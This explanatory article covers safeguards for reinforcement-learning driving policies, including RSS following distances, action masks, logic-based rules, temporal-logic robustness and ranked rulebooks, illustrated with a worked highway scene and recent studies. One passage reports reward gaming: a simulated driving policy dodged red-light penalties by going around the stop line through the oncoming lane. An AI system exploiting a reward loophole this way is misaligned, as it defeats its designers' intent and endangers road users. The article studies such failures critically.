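# Rule-based and model-based safeguards for reinforcement-learning driving policies, and readable rules learned from those policies

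## What is a reinforcement-learning driving policy, and why does it need safeguards?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that decides what the car does next, such as holding its speed, braking or pulling out to overtake. Engineers can write this decision logic by hand, or a computer can learn it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It drives in simulation, receives a score after every step, and adjusts its choices to raise the total score. The resulting policy is usually a neural network with roughly half a million to several million adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the car will do in a given situation, and training does not guarantee that the car won't crash.

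Researchers therefore add safeguards, which are any mechanisms outside the learned policy that check, restrict or replace its actions. They also try to turn the network into rules that an engineer or a regulator can read. *Safe and Reliable AI for Autonomous Systems* (Plinge, Kontes and colleagues, 2024) treats both reliability and explainability as conditions for putting such systems on the road.

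### Where the policy sits in the car

A self-driving car's perception software first uses sensor data to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides the next step, planning, into three tasks. Mission planning chooses the roads, much as a satellite navigation device does. Behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres along those roads, such as slowing down or stopping. Local planning, which many engineers call motion planning, turns the chosen manoeuvre into a smooth, obstacle-free path that the vehicle can physically follow. Controllers then work the steering, throttle and brakes.

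A learned policy most often replaces the behaviour planner. *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a design from Ford, in which reinforcement learning picks the manoeuvre and conventional feedback control carries it out. The design separates the two tasks because learning both at once may take a great deal of training data. Other policies output steering and acceleration directly. End-to-end models go furthest, using a single network to turn camera images into a planned trajectory.

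Planning also requires predicting what other road users will do, and many systems have a separate module for this. Most reinforcement-learning planners do not, as Ilievski and colleagues point out. Instead, the network learns how other traffic behaves while it learns to drive. This makes the system simpler and faster, but engineers can't inspect the predictions separately.

### State, action, reward, policy and Q-value

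One highway scene serves as the example throughout. The controlled car, which is the one the policy drives, travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 70 m behind a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the cars collide after 14 seconds if neither changes speed or lane. The controlled car can keep its speed, brake, accelerate or change lane.

The state is the information the policy has at one moment, which here is the two speeds, the gap, and whatever is in the next lane. The Ford policy receives 27 numbers, four for each of up to six surrounding vehicles and three for the controlled car. An action is something the policy can choose to do. Nageshrao and colleagues combine four speed choices (maintain, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with three lane choices (keep, left, right), which makes 12 actions.

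The reward is a score the car receives after each step, based on a formula that people write. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, the car earns reward for forward progress (weight 1.5) and speed (weight 0.5), gets 10 for reaching its destination and loses 5 for a collision. The policy is the function that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ (gamma), at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

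The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking that action in a given state. If the car chooses as well as possible from then on, the Q-value obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the next state and a′ the next action; E is the average over possible outcomes. In an invented example for the highway scene, one second at 30 m/s earns 1 point, γ is 0.9, and the next state, with the gap down to 65 m, is worth 9 points. Keeping speed then has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If braking earns 0.8 and leads to a state worth 8.5, its Q-value is 8.45, so the policy keeps its speed. That is reasonable at 70 m, where the car still has plenty of time to brake or change lane. At 10 m the same action leads to a state with few ways to avoid a collision, so its Q-value should be far lower.

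The car has no table of true Q-values, so the Ford network estimates them. During training it usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It then compares the estimate for that action with the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next state, and adjusts itself to shrink the difference. A second family of methods, policy gradients, directly raises the probability of actions that led to high scores, instead of choosing actions by Q-value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) belongs to this family, and much of the recent driving work uses it. With either approach, the car has to make mistakes to learn. Nageshrao and colleagues give the example of a barricaded lane, which a standard learner may have to hit several times before it stops driving there.

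Hence the simulators. Five simulators and datasets come up repeatedly in the experiments of later sections:

- highway-env is a lightweight simulator of multi-lane roads, merges and roundabouts, with cars as simple moving rectangles.
- CARLA is a photorealistic city simulator, detailed but slow, which makes it less suitable for very large training runs.
- CommonRoad is a collection of benchmark traffic scenarios for testing motion planners.
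- highD contains the paths of vehicles that drones filmed on German motorways.
- inD contains similar drone recordings from German intersections.

### Where reinforcement learning is used now

The largest recent experiments use self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving traffic and learn from each other's behaviour. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator named Gigaflow, which took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Reward weights varied from one simulated driver to the next, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Although the policy was trained without human driving data, it beat specialised systems on CARLA and on two benchmarks built from recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax. In a long simulated test it averaged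 more than 3 million km between incidents.

Other groups have found it hard to match Gigaflow's results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. On one set of CARLA routes, their two models had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, although the model that was better at avoiding collisions came close to Gigaflow on that measure.

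A policy trained only by driving among copies of itself (self-play) can also learn habits that work among those copies but surprise human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested self-play policies in recorded human traffic. With pure self-play, the controlled car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Keeping the policy close to a model built from 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. The recorded drivers could not react to the controlled car, so neither rate is a forecast for real roads.

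Three papers from 2026 extend self-play. *SHRED* trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* adapts a policy to a new city using only a map of that city. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues) uses a self-play policy as the teacher for a camera-based network. On a photorealistic test, this network scored 38.5, while versions of the same network that learned from human driving scored 35.7 to 38.1.

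The other main use of reinforcement learning is to fine-tune an end-to-end model that has already learned to imitate recorded human drivers, using rewards for safety, comfort and progress. In *IRL-VLA* (2025), for example, a second network learns to predict the reward and scores the driving model's output. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of such systems and finds that results on the most popular benchmark are now so close that small differences mean little, and that tests on real vehicles are scarce and hard to compare.

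### Why a collision penalty does not make the policy safe

Penalising crashes in the reward may not prevent them, even when the learning algorithm works correctly, because the algorithm maximises average reward. Suppose that in the highway scene a third car is coming up fast in the left lane, and that squeezing out in front of it gains 0.5 reward compared with waiting. The manoeuvre ends in a crash once in 1,000 times, and the penalty for a crash is 100. The expected loss is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1, which leaves a net gain of 0.4, so the policy learns to take the risk every time.

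The designer can raise the penalty. Above 500, this overtake lowers the average reward. But if the crash happens once in a million times, the penalty has to exceed 500,000, and a penalty that large makes training difficult. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why. Let p be the probability of an accident and r the penalty, with all accident-free drives scoring between −1 and 1. The penalty must be much larger than 1/p to have any effect, and the variance of the total reward then grows with p × r², which is 250,000 for one crash in a million and a penalty of 500,000. If the policy trains on batches of 10,000 simulated overtakes, about 99 of every 100 batches contain no crash, and the policy learns nothing about crashes from them. The remaining batch contains one crash, which lowers the batch's average reward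 by 50 points and disrupts learning.

Published penalties are much smaller than this. The 2024 reward above gives 10 for arriving and −5 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a car that crashes on 60% of its drives averages +1, which is better than the 0 it would get for staying parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the crash rate at which driving and not driving earn the same reward. For all nine published reward functions they tested, that rate was higher than the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers in the United States. Even for the strictest, it was about 2,000 times as high. More recent rewards have also kept modest penalties. In the Tartu experiments, the heaviest penalty for hitting another vehicle at 30 m/s equals the reward for reaching 16 waypoints, though a crash under that setting also ends the drive and forfeits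 any remaining reward.

Gigaflow is the best counterexample, since its policy learned from an ordinary weighted reward and still crashed very rarely in simulated traffic. That low measured rate does not prove that the policy will stay out of a dangerous gap.

A fixed collision penalty scores a near-collision the same as a safe drive, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Some rewards therefore include a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks, so the policy receives a penalty before contact. This helps learning because near misses are much more common than crashes. However, the penalty is still one term in the same average, and a large enough gain in speed can outweigh it.

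In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer takes safety out of the reward and defines a separate cost, say 1 for each crash, whose average must stay within a limit. If the limit is 0.001 per overtake, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 overtakes meets it. Even a limit of zero does not rule out crashes, because the algorithm can only estimate the average from the drives it has simulated. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests one such method on groups of cars, with 2,000 training episodes and ten episodes per evaluation. At that scale, a crash that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would happen about twice in training and would not appear in about 99 of every 100 evaluations.

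These averages are all based on simulated traffic. On a real road, the car ahead may be towing a swaying trailer or may brake harder than any simulated car did, and the network's Q-values for those situations are extrapolations. Nageshrao and colleagues warn that sensor noise and approximation errors can lead even a fully trained policy to an unsafe action. In CARLA, the Tartu models sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns although they had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training map had no similar turns.

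They also found a failure with a different cause, a loophole in the reward. Their simulator penalized a car for running a red light when it crossed a stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane. More training would not fix this, because the reward did not penalize it.

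### What written rules offer, and where they fail

A hand-written rule such as "do not change lane if a vehicle in the target lane is too close" avoids these problems. Safe-distance formulas can define "too close", and the rule then applies to every dangerous gap, including the first. Ilievski and colleagues note that engineers can inspect the rules line by line, predict what the program will do, and trace a bad decision to the instruction that caused it. Engineers can also prove that the program is safe within stated limits.

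These systems work only within narrow limits, though. One system in the review provably obeys its traffic rules, but only if the car can observe everything around it, which no real car can do. A common design, the state machine, lists every situation and every permitted transition between situations, and the list grows quickly when junctions, pedestrians and several lanes are combined. Noisy sensor data can also make a rule with a sharp threshold flip back and forth as the measured distance fluctuates.

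The second weakness of hand-written rules is excessive caution. If a rule requires 100 m of free road behind the controlled car before it may pull out, the car will stay behind a slow leader at 25 m/s for a very long time in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect hand-written policies to be too simple for the variety of real traffic, and stress that an overly defensive car disrupts the normal flow. Nageshrao and colleagues add that rules cover only the situations their designers thought of.

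Each approach is weak roughly where the other is strong, and several of these papers propose combining them. Ilievski and colleagues speculate that future planners will consist of learned components supervised by programmed logic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the network learn only what they call desires, such as which gap to aim for, and leave the trajectory to a planner with hard safety constraints that no reward can override.

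## How can a driving rule block an unsafe manoeuvre?

The simplest safeguard is a written rule that tests an action before the car carries it out. If the action fails, the rule removes it and the policy chooses from the remaining actions. Suppose in the highway scene the policy gives "change left" a Q-value of 9.4, "keep speed" 9.1 and "brake" 8.45. If a fast car is coming up in the left lane, a lane-change rule removes "change left" and the car keeps its speed. The rule does not change the network or its Q-values.

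Some systems let the policy choose an action, then replace it if it fails the rule's test. Others remove all the failing actions before the policy chooses, which engineers call masking. In both cases, the car's safety depends on what the rule tests and on the numbers in it.

### Early checks on gap and time to collision

Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, combined a Q-learning policy with a formal safety check. The policy took 13 numbers as input and learned to stay close to a desired speed by changing lanes on simulated highways. It caused no collisions while learning and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, later rebuilt the method for comparison. They write that the program checks actions from the highest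 Q-value to the lowest and takes the first one that passes the safety check.

At Ford, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler check in an early version of the 12-action policy from the previous section. An action passes if

d − T · v > d_min

where d is the gap to the other car, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, T is 3 seconds and d_min is 15 m. In other words, at least 15 m must remain if the gap goes on closing for three more seconds. In the highway scene, 70 − 3 × 5 = 55 m, so keeping speed passes. It goes on passing for eight seconds, until the gap is down to 30 m.

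When the check fails and the controlled car is the faster one, the car holds its speed if the time to collision is above 3 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s² between 3 and 2 seconds, and brakes at 4 m/s² below that. For a lane change, the program applies the same check to the car ahead and to the front and rear cars in the target lane. A lane change takes five seconds, and the program repeats the check every second so the car can turn back halfway. Another rule forbids moving left from the leftmost lane.

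In simulated traffic with up to 30 other cars, the resulting policy drove faster on average than a rule-based driver that could also change lanes. The advantage disappeared in dense traffic, where changing lanes was neither safe nor useful.

But the Ford check accounts only for current speeds. Suppose the gap has shrunk to 31 m, which still passes, and the leader then brakes at 8 m/s². The leader stops after 39 m, so the controlled car has 70 m to stop. At 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the Ford simulation, the controlled car needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s, so it hits the leader even if it reacts at once.

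### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with this case by assuming that the leader may brake as hard as it can at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in 2017 at Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS has rules for several situations, including side-by-side driving and right of way. The one that matters most on a highway is the minimum following distance:

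d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the strongest acceleration that the rear car might apply during the response time.
- b_min is the braking rate that the rear car is sure to reach once it has responded.
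- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time, in case it was speeding up when the front car began to brake. The third term is the distance the rear car then needs to stop from its new speed, v_r + ρ·a. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes. Comparing stopping points is enough as long as b_min is no larger than b_max. If the rear car can brake harder than the front car, the two may come closest while both are still moving, and the calculation needs an extra case.

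For the highway scene, let ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The two columns differ only in how hard the controlled car is guaranteed to brake.

| | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response time | 15.3 m | 15.3 m |
| Braking distance of the controlled car, from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Stopping distance of the front car (subtracted) | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
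| Required gap | about 96 m | about 56 m |
| Verdict on a gap of 70 m | too short | long enough |

So the same formula rules out the 70 m gap under one assumption and allows it under the other, with the change at a braking rate of about 5.1 m/s². With b_min at 6 m/s², increasing the response time from half a second to one second raises the required gap from 56 m to about 77 m, which makes 70 m too short again.

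RSS also prescribes a "proper response" when the gap is too short. Within the response time, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder and continue until the distance is safe again.

### Who chooses the braking rate?

In practice, the car's developer chooses the values used in the RSS formula, though a regulator could set limits. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that developers have to make about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake or how long a driver takes to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies can both follow the standard and still disagree about whether 70 m is enough.

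The maximum braking rate differs between research papers. Ford's simulated car can brake at up to 4 m/s², and Yan and colleagues allow 6 m/s². *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) limits the policy to 2 m/s², because research found that ordinary drivers seldom brake harder. That rate is comfortable, but a car limited to it would need a gap of about 216 m in the highway scene.

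A single braking value is also hard to justify for all conditions. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road may manage only 4 m/s² on a wet one, so a rule that assumes the dry value would still accept the 70 m gap in the rain. A rule that assumes the wet value would be safe in both conditions but would make the car more cautious than necessary on dry roads.

### An RSS mask on a policy trained against an adversary

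He and colleagues combined an RSS mask with a policy that they trained to withstand false observations and unfavourable traffic. The policy receives 15 numbers about the controlled car and up to six neighbours, and chooses whether the car should keep its speed, accelerate, slow down, or change lane to the left or right.

The mask compares each gap with an RSS distance:

- If the front car is too close, the policy may not accelerate.
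- If the car behind is too close, it may not slow down.
- If the front or rear car in a neighbouring lane is too close, it may not move into that lane. Here the mask multiplies the RSS distance by a factor above 1, because the gap may shrink during the lane change.

To block an action, the program adds minus infinity to that action's score before converting the scores into probabilities. The action then has a probability of exactly zero.

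The RSS distance in the mask comes from an Intel variant for smoother braking, in which deceleration builds up gradually. The limit is on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

d_min = v_r·T + ½·a_r·T² − ⅙·j·T³ + (v_r + a_r·T − ½·j·T²)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here a_r is the rear car's acceleration at the start, j is the maximum jerk, and T is the time until the car brakes at b_min. With an invented jerk limit of 10 m/s³, no initial acceleration and a b_min of 4 m/s², the car reaches full braking after 0.4 seconds, and the required distance in the highway scene is about 79 m.

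This mask is weaker than RSS because it never blocks keeping speed. If the required gap is 79 m and the actual gap is 70 m, RSS requires braking, while the mask only blocks acceleration. The controlled car can therefore continue at 30 m/s and close in on the leader unless the learned policy slows it down. If another car is tailgating, the mask also blocks slowing down, however close the leader is.

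The adversary is a second neural network that trains alongside the policy and works against it. It changes the observed numbers, within a fixed bound, so that the policy's action probabilities shift as far as possible. It also simulates unfavourable traffic by putting the most weight on the actions with the lowest expected reward. The two networks play a zero-sum game:

max over π, min over Δ of E[ Σ γᵗ·r + β·J ], where J = (α − 1)·J_o + α·J_d

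The policy is π, the adversary's changes are Δ, and β sets how much those changes count in training. J_o measures how far the action probabilities move under false observations, J_d is the expected reward under the adversary's weighting, and α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. Because α − 1 is negative, the adversary lowers J by making J_o large and J_d small. The policy learns to keep J_o small and J_d large, so its action probabilities change little when its observations are slightly wrong.

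He and colleagues trained five versions of each policy for 400 episodes in normal highway traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator, then tested them in light, normal and dense traffic, with and without attacks on the observations. The four comparison policies had no mask. D3QN is a refined form of Q-learning, PPO is the policy-gradient method from the previous section, SAC (soft actor-critic) also rewards variety in the actions, and OARL trains against an adversary that alters only observations. The table gives collisions without and with attacks, apparently per ten episodes.

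| Policy | Light traffic | Normal traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 0.68 / 3.70 | 1.02 / 4.68 | 2.84 / 6.24 |
| PPO | 0.88 / 7.86 | 1.32 / 9.02 | 4.24 / 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.06 / 1.30 | 0.28 / 4.14 | 0.72 / 6.42 |
| OARL | 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 2.18 / 1.58 |
| He and colleagues | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The masked policy gave up little speed for this. In dense traffic without attacks, it averaged 30.9 m/s, compared with 31.7 m/s for OARL and 21.8 to 30.1 m/s for the other three. On a motorway on-ramp, which none of the policies had seen in training, it merged successfully in every test episode, while the others' success rates under attack ranged from 87% (D3QN) to 99% (OARL). It was also the fastest there, at 24.1 m/s, while the next best averaged 18.3 m/s without attacks.

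It is harder to say how much of this is due to the mask, because the comparison policies lacked both the mask and the full adversary, and no test had one without the other. OARL is the closest comparison, and its collisions in dense traffic suggest that resistance to false observations is not enough by itself. The mask also probably worked with correct distances, because He and colleagues describe its input as the original state, while the attacked policy received an altered one. A real car may lack this advantage, since a sensor error on the road would affect both the mask and the policy. Having no crashes in 500 episodes (100 for each of five versions) is still compatible with a true rate of about one crash in 170.

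Another test used a small, slow robot vehicle in an empty 8-by-8-metre laboratory space. Under attack, all five versions of the masked policy kept going straight, while every D3QN and SAC version turned off course. Because there were no obstacles, the experiment tested the policy's steadiness, not the collision rule. He and colleagues name the lack of a theoretical guarantee as the main limitation of their method, although the paper's title includes the phrase "safety guarantees".

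### Rules written in first-order logic

A mask can also consist of logical statements instead of distance formulas. Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, wrote their mask in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. A neuro-symbolic approach combines a neural network with explicit rules like these.

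At each step the program turns the sensor data into facts: every vehicle has an identity number, a lane, a position, a size and a speed. It divides the area around the controlled car into eight sections, such as front, back left and right, and uses rules to decide which of them are busy. Further rules derive the permitted actions. One of them reads, in the programming language Prolog:

`safe_actions(Action) :- left_is_valid, left_is_safe, Action = left_lane_change.`

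Under the rule, moving left is safe if there is a lane to the left and the car can enter it without a collision. The program lists every action that at least one rule permits, and a Q-learning policy picks the one with the highest Q-value from that list. The list always includes staying in lane.

In this design, a separate set of rules controls the speed, not the policy. With a free road ahead, the car accelerates to the speed limit. Behind another car, at a gap D larger than a critical distance C, its acceleration is (v_f² − v_r²) / (2·(D − C)). Assuming a critical distance of 20 m, the highway scene gives (625 − 900) / 100 = −2.75 m/s². This is far more braking than needed, because the formula ignores the distance the leader covers while the car brakes. If the leader holds a steady 25 m/s, braking at 0.25 m/s² would be enough to match its speed and leave a 20 m gap.

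Sharifi and colleagues trained the policy for 1,500 episodes on an 840 m stretch of road, among recorded vehicles from the highD dataset. With the rules, the policy received no penalties for collisions or for leaving the road, while an otherwise identical policy without them received both.

For the final test, Sharifi and colleagues switched the rules off for both policies. In 50 episodes in the direction of travel used for training, the policy that had learned with rules crashed twice and the other crashed 14 times. The policy that had learned with rules also finished sooner and changed lanes 43 times, compared with 204 for the other. In the opposite direction the crash counts were closer, at 3 and 5, but only the policy that had learned without rules left the road, which it did 33 times. Sharifi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining crashes to the recorded cars, which could not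 react to a simulated car in their way.

They conclude that symbolic rules carry over easily to new environments. But no rules were active when the direction changed, so their test supports only the narrower claim that a policy trained with rules drives better even without them. The training results, which come from one recorded highway, are the only evidence of how well the rules themselves block unsafe manoeuvres.

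### When another driver breaks the rules

All these checks make assumptions about other drivers, and the 2026 experiments of Yan and colleagues show what happens when those assumptions fail. Their method calculates a safe distance to the front and rear cars in the current lane and in the next one. Each of the four distances is either kept or not, which gives 16 combinations, and a table lists the permitted actions for each. If only the front car in the current lane is too close, the controlled car may slow down or change lane. Unlike the mask of He and colleagues, this one does not let the car keep its speed.

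After a rejection, Mirchevska and colleagues' program tries the action with the next-highest Q-value from the same network. Yan and colleagues instead use up to 11 networks, each trained for a particular set of actions. If the table rejects the first network's choice, a network that has learned to drive without that action proposes another.

The tests ran in CARLA on a two-lane road. In ordinary traffic, the rebuilt 2018 check and the new method both finished every test episode without a collision, while a plain Q-learning policy did so in 8.6% of them. In the harder test, cars in the next lane could suddenly force their way in when the controlled car came near.

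| Method | Collision-free, ordinary traffic | Collision-free, forced cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| 2018-style check | 100% | 38.0% |
| 2018-style check with the new mappings | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full method of Yan and colleagues | 100% | 92.9% |

The highway scene shows why cut-ins are difficult. With b_min at 6 m/s², the 70 m gap is long enough. If a car doing 25 m/s then pulls in 20 m ahead, the gap is 36 m shorter than the required 56 m, although the controlled car never chose a forbidden action. If the new leader brakes hard, a collision is unavoidable without a lane change. RSS accepts this because its aim is that the controlled car never causes an accident, and it holds a driver who cuts in too closely responsible.

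Most of the improvement came from what Yan and colleagues call mappings, which translate the traffic situation into the terms of the rules. One mapping treats a car near the lane marking as if it were in both lanes, so the safety check can react before the car has finished cutting in. Adding the mappings to the old check raised its collision-free rate from 38.0% to 87.5%, and the additional networks and a different reward raised it further to 92.9%. Without the mappings, the full method's rate fell to 37.7%.

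Yan and colleagues' method avoided all collisions only in the ordinary traffic in their tests, although they conclude that it stays collision-free in training and in use. With forced cut-ins, the controlled car crashed in 7.1% of episodes on the two-lane road and in 13.4% on the multi-lane road. Conditions were also mild for a highway. The controlled car never exceeded 10 m/s, the others started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the simulator supplied every position and speed without error.

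### Too cautious and incomplete

Written rules can be too cautious or miss cases, and the second weakness is easy to find in these studies. The Ford check does not account for a braking lead vehicle, the mask of He and colleagues can forbid braking when it is necessary, and the 2018-style check fails in most episodes with forced cut-ins.

The published results show less evidence of excessive caution. The masked policy of He and colleagues was at most slightly slower than its fastest competitor, and on the ramp it was faster. Neither Ford's policy nor that of Mirchevska and colleagues did worse than the rule-based drivers in their tests. But the simulated traffic had usable gaps, and the RSS formula becomes restrictive when there are few. Suppose the controlled car has slowed to 25 m/s to join a lane in which everyone drives at that speed. With b_min at 4 m/s², it needs 58 m in front and 58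 m behind, or about 120 m between the two cars. With b_min at 6 m/s², it still needs about 65 m between them. Drivers who keep the recommended two-second gap leave 50 m, so the car cannot merge under either assumption. Human drivers can merge because the car behind usually makes room, which the formula does not take into account.

Sharifi and colleagues argue that an engineer can add or correct a logical rule without changing the learning algorithm. This is an advantage over a network, but someone must first notice that a rule is missing or wrong, and their experiments do not include a rule change. Pek, Zahn and Althoff, who work on verifying manoeuvres at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, point out that proofs reduce the need for testing. Once a car is proven to obey its specifications, tests only have to establish whether those specifications are sufficient. Establishing this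 is the difficult part, as the cut-in results show.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) instead describes a safety module that learns dangerous patterns from past driving data. The module significantly reduced collisions on a simulated three-lane highway. A learned module can detect dangers that no engineer listed, but engineers can't read it like a rule.

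Nageshrao and colleagues kept training their policy on cases in which the safety check had intervened, and interventions became rarer but never stopped. They suggest that the network may still be making mistakes, and that the "rigid and static safety rules" may be rejecting actions that were safe in the circumstances. Counting interventions can't distinguish these causes, because it shows only how often the rule and the policy disagreed. To find out which was right, someone has to work out what the other cars could have done next, for example by calculating their reachable sets, meaning all the positions they could occupy at a given time.

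## How can traffic rules shape what the policy learns?

Engineers can score a policy's actions against the traffic rules during training instead of blocking actions on the road. The policy loses reward when it breaks a rule, so it learns to break rules less often, and after training it usually drives without any rule check. Scoring can also teach a policy to prepare for a rule that does not apply yet, such as by moving back to the right lane well before a no-overtaking sign. Scoring requires rules precise enough for a program to apply, and engineers have to decide what the car should do when two rules conflict.

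### Turning a traffic rule into a number

"Do not cross a solid line" has to hold at every moment of a manoeuvre. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements of this kind. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as G ("globally", at every step), F ("finally", at some step) and U ("until") to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The rule becomes:

G(¬crosses_solid_line)

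where ¬ means "not". A manoeuvre either satisfies this formula or breaks it, which is crude for learning, because a wheel 5 cm over the line gets the same verdict as a car fully in the oncoming lane.

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses measured quantities instead. Let y(t) be the distance in metres from the car's left side to the line, negative once the car is over it. The rule is then G(y(t) ≥ 0). Its robustness, which measures how clearly the car keeps or breaks the rule, is the smallest value of y(t). If the distance goes from 0.6 m to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0.4 m, the robustness is +0.1. If the car drifts half a metre over the line, the robustness is −0.5. As *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains, a positive score means the formula holds, and its size shows by how much. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or"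 takes the higher.

In the highway scene, suppose the safe following distance is 56 m and the controlled car plans to keep its speed for three seconds. The gap shrinks from 70 to 65, 60 and 55 m, so the margins are 14, 9, 4 and −1 m. The robustness of the plan is the smallest margin, −1, even though the gap is long enough at the start.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) used robustness as the reward for a robot that learned to place toast. However, the standard robustness score ignores how long a violation lasts. Crossing the line by half a metre scores −0.5 whether the car stays there for one second or ten. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

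### Rulebooks: which rule gives way?

Sometimes a car can't keep every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in such cases. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. A rulebook is a ranked set of these rules. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered, and then some pairs of trajectories are unordered too.

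Suppose a van has stopped in the controlled car's lane, beside a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car should keep 1 m of clearance from the van. It has three options (the distances are invented):

| Manoeuvre | Van blocks the way | Missing clearance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | yes | 0 m | 0 m |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | 0.7 m | 0 m |
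| Cross the line | no | 0 m | 0.8 m |

If the rules are ranked collision, blockage, clearance, line, from most to least important, the car crosses the line, because stopping would break the blockage rule and squeezing past would break the clearance rule. If the line rule ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past. Censi and colleagues planned a similar manoeuvre for their test vehicle, a Renault Zoe, and the two rankings produced these two paths.

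Suppose a car is approaching in the other lane, so that crossing the line would cause a collision. Under both orders the controlled car squeezes past the van, because blockage ranks above clearance. To make it wait, the designer must rank clearance above blockage and leave the line at the bottom. The car then crosses if the other lane is empty and otherwise stops. This matches Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code. According to the government bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, the rule bans crossing a solid line unless it is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear.

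The ranking of rules can also determine which collision the planner accepts when it can't avoid one. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 m/s and with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed.

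Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should settle such priorities after a public debate. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, makes large rulebooks easier to adjust by ranking groups of rules, such as those for safety or comfort. An algorithm then swaps the priorities of groups until the ranking matches people's comparisons of trajectories as closely as possible.

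### Why a ranking is hard to put into a reward

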